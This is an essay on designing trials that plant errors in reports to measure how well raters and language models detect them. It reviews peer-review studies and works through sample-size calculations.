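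Planting too many errors can change how people read. If a report is obviously terrible, a rater may stop looking once they have enough reasons to reject it. Language models have a similar weakness. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the planted flaws when a file of C code contained one, but only 39% when it contained nine. For routine checks, planting two or three errors in one of every five reports should be enough. A trial needs more errors per report to keep the cost down.

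Raters may spot planted errors because the wording is clumsy, the document's edit history shows a change, or the organiser always alters numbers. They may also look up the original. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a trial with ten planted errors in each of five papers, used older articles that the trainee doctors were unlikely to have read. This problem is easier to avoid with model reports, since raters can't find an unpublished report online.

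Raters should know that some reports contain planted errors, but not which ones or how many. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o reported one error in a passage when the prompt didn't say how many there were, and six when the prompt said there were six. A Claude model's count fell from eleven to two when the prompt said there were two. A stated number could easily influence people in the same way. The organiser also needs a clean copy, so that no planted error reaches the client.

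### What peer reviewers missed

Medical journals have tested how many planted errors expert readers find. According to a BMJ editorial, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. Of the 221 who replied, half found two or fewer, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Results did not differ significantly between the trial's groups, one of which did not know it was in a study.

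*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports a larger trial of whether training helps. The researchers took three published papers, disguised their origin, and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. After 609 reviewers agreed to take part, the researchers randomly assigned them to a one-day workshop, a self-study package or no training, and sent all of them the first paper. Those who returned a review received the second paper two to three months after the training, and the third about six months later.

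| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Self-study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 (24%) | 2.96 (33%) | 3.14 (35%) |
| Third paper | 2.71 (30%) | 3.18 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

The differences on the second paper were clear, but those on the third were not significant after adjustment. People without training did better on the third paper than on the second, perhaps because of practice or because the third paper's errors were easier to find.

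*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, shows that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flawed way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the context of a study. In a different experiment, cited in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the reviewers of a fictitious paper didn't notice that its results didn't support its conclusions.

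These figures are not detection rates for paid raters of model outputs. The reviewers in the training trial worked for free, knew the papers were part of a study, and may have stopped early because the papers were so bad. Some realised that someone had deliberately altered a published article and looked harder. Still, these experts had three weeks to read each paper and missed about two thirds of the major errors.

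Such trials are rare. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reviews 22 randomised trials, of which only two used papers with planted errors. A Cochrane review concludes that training may slightly improve error detection. It also concludes that emails reminding reviewers to use reporting checklists probably make little difference to how completely papers report their methods and results. This second finding is only weak evidence against checklists for raters, because it concerns what authors reported, not what reviewers found.

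### A trial for each rule

Neither Godlee's trial nor Schroter's tested a reading rate, a role, a scenario or a limit on checklist length. The comparisons below would test these on long model reports. Both groups in each comparison would get the same total rater time, because raters find more errors with almost any method if they spend longer on it.

| Rule | Group with the rule | Comparison group |
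|---|---|---|
| Reading-rate limit | One rater reads for two hours | Three raters read for 40 minutes each |
| Perspective roles | Three raters with different roles | Three raters with the same general instructions |
| Scenario | One rater carries out a set task | One rater reads freely |
| Capped checklist | One rater with eight questions | One rater with 24 questions |

The first comparison tests how best to spend two hours. Comparing one slow reader with one fast reader would give the slow reader more time, so it couldn't separate the effect of pace from the effect of extra work. In the second comparison, everyone should read the whole report with no set tasks. The checklist's eight questions should also appear on the longer list, and the planted errors should include some that only the longer list covers and some that neither list covers.

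The organiser should assign raters and reports at random, after grouping raters by experience so that no method gets all the experts. Two people who don't know which method a rater used then decide which entries match a planted error. In Schroter's training trial, two such assessors agreed closely on the number of errors each reviewer had found (an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). But for *FLAWS*, annotators disagreed in 11% of cases about whether a model had identified the error. An adjudicator checks the entries that match no planted error, since some will be real errors.

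The main outcomes are planted errors found per hour and false reports per hour. If false reports weren't counted, a method that made people log every doubtful sentence would look excellent. The organiser should also follow up people who drop out. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who left after the first paper had found fewer major errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so losing such people from only one group could create a false difference between the groups.

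### How many readings a trial needs

Each planted error that a rater has a chance to find counts as one error reading. To compare detection rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about this many:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a rise from 40% to 50%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01, or about 384 error readings per group.

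That would be enough if every error reading were independent, but a tired or careless rater will miss several errors in the same report. The intraclass correlation measures how similar results are within one reading. If it is 0.1 and each report has ten planted errors, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. This gives 730 error readings, or 73 document readings, per group. With fewer errors in each report, the trial needs more document readings.

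| Planted errors per report | Document readings per group |
|---|---|
| 3 | 154 |
| 5 | 108 |
| 10 | 73 |
| 20 | 56 |

Ten errors, or one every three pages, seems a reasonable compromise for a 9,000-word report. Using 20 would save only 17 readings and make the report much less believable.

The 0.1 is an assumption, and a pilot should check it. At 0.3, each group would need 142 readings. Detecting a rise of only five points, from 40% to 45%, would take about 290 even at 0.1. If the same rater reads several reports, those readings will also resemble one another, and the trial will need more of them. Testing all four rules at once makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction raises the 73 readings to about 104.

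In a trial of reviewer roles, the unit of analysis is the team, because assigning roles is supposed to help people find different errors. If three generalists together find 62% of the errors and the trial has to detect a rise to 72%, each group in the trial needs about 65 teams of three, or 195 individual readings.

A trial of scenarios alone, with 73 two-hour readings in each group, would take 292 hours of rater time. At $20 an hour, that is about $5,800, not counting the work of planting errors and checking the logs. The ratings for POLLUX, the Russian writing test, cost about 45 times as much.
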